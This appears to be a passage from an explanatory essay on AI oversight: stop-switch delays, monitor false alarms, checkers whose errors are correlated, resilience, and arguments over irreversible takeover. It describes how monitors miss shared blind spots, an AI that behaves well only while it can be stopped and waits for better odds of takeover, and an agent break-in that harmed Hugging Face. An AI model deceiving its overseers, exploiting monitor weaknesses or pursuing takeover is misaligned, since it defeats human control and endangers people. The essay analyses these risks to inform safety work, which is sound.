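The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Lift brakes work on the same principle, so a failure of the safety system stops the lift.

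The 35 seconds begin only after a person or program decides to stop the job. By then an agent may already have damaged other people's computers, and stopping it doesn't undo the damage.

Stopping on suspicion also interrupts a lot of harmless work. Suppose one job in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of dangerous jobs and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million jobs, it will flag 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 100 false alarms for each real one. Reviewers will be tempted to dismiss the alerts.

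OpenAI also proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky the run is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and accepts that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. Writing down the argument helps reviewers find its gaps, but they can still miss a false assumption that all the evidence depends on.

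### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of dangerous outputs. If their errors are independent, all three will miss one dangerous output in a million. But if half of each checker's misses are outputs that the other two also miss, all three will miss one in 200, about 5,000 times as many.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, whose questions usually had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.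 One model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Picking at random is a low standard of comparison, because exam writers choose tempting wrong answers. Some shared errors may also be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong, and the best models would all give those answers. But Kim and colleagues also tested one model grading another. The grader scored less accurate models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

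*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 problems wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had failed on 70% of the problems independently, there would probably have been no problem that all 37 got wrong. On one problem, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Adding more models therefore helps much less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models pulled the vote down, but shared errors mattered too. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. (At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of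 the questions, which sounds impressive, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would manage 98.7%.)

For checking an AI's work, a method that works differently from the AI is more useful than another language model. If an AI writes a program, developers can run tests on it, prove some of its properties and have a person read it. These methods cost more, but they are less likely to all miss the same bug. They can still do so if they all rely on the same mistaken idea of what the program should do.

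### Recovering from failure

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would make everyone depend on those few not failing.

Suppose 100 clinics share one system for patient records, and a faulty AI agent wipes it. All 100 have to close. If each clinic had its own system, the same mistake might close only one, and a backup from the night before would limit the loss to a day's records. The backup works whether an AI, a thief or a flood destroyed the original, so it is worth having even if today's predictions about AI are wrong. However, separate systems cost more to run, and they offer less protection if they all use the same faulty agent.

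OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes giving advanced AI to the people who defend computer systems, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It also lists poorly funded maintenance and recovery among problems that have lasted for decades.

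Resilience has no guarantee like the quantiliser's. It reduces the harm from mistakes that people survive and notice, but if a patient dies because a doctor had the wrong records, restoring the right ones from a backup doesn't undo the death.

### A mistake that nobody can take back

People can stop an AI and repair the damage only if they are still able to act after its mistake. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can assume this about a superintelligence. Engineers normally learn from failures, as they did from the many bridges that fell down. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone the first time it acted on them, so people would have to get its goals right on the first attempt that mattered. It might also behave well for as long as people could stop it, so its good record would be weak evidence that its goals were right.

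Christiano replied in 2022 that even if people must succeed on the first critical attempt, they can learn beforehand from weaker systems, which can fail in similar ways while people are still able to correct them. After the July break-in, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and added safeguards. This reply is less reassuring about failures that appear only when an AI is powerful enough to escape correction. Earlier behavior may give no warning of them, just as a million 0s gave the ideal predictor no warning of the 1s that followed.

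Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will suddenly have so much power. They expect organisations to hand important decisions to AI over decades, so that people see many small failures before a large one is possible. AI companies have moved much faster with their own research. Claude already writes almost all the research code of Leike's team at Anthropic. Hospitals and power grids may well be slower, but a loss of control would probably begin at the companies building the most capable systems.

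A fallible AI might also fail at taking control. If a takeover required ten steps, and the AI had a 10% chance of giving itself away at each, it would succeed about 35% of the time. That is still a terrible risk, and an AI that understood the odds might wait for better ones. The argument doesn't apply to accidents, which don't require a successful plan.

Quantilisation and worst-case planning don't depend on a chance to correct mistakes, because they restrict the agent before it acts. The quantiliser's limit applies to human extinction just as it does to a market crash. But nobody can measure how often ordinary plans would lead to extinction, and people would want a superintelligence mainly for tasks that ordinary plans almost never accomplish.

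Yudkowsky's objection is a strong reason not to give a system wide powers merely because it has behaved well so far, but a much weaker reason to stop correcting systems that can't yet do irreversible harm. Developers could keep irreversible actions under human control for as long as possible. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and only 20 are irreversible, a person has time to examine those 20. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. Deleting a database without a backup is clearly irreversible, sending an email is less obviously so, and the protein research looked harmless when the AI did it.

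### The competitive cost of caution

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses, according to The Next Web. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored all its research this way could do only about 83% as much, as if it lost two months a year. The pause after the July break-in halted only some of OpenAI's training, and for only two weeks. If such pauses were the only harm from an accident, this much monitoring would not be worthwhile for the company.

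Accidents also harm other people, as the break-in harmed Hugging Face, and a company's profits don't fully reflect that harm. Competition makes the problem worse because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, two companies may both prefer that both be careful, but each gains an advantage if it alone is less careful.

OpenAI has proposed shared rules to reduce this pressure. Under the plan, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

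A company also needs a way to know whether its rivals are keeping to the rules, or it will have the same reason to cut corners as before. OpenAI therefore wants governments to change companies' incentives and make it easier to monitor what they do.
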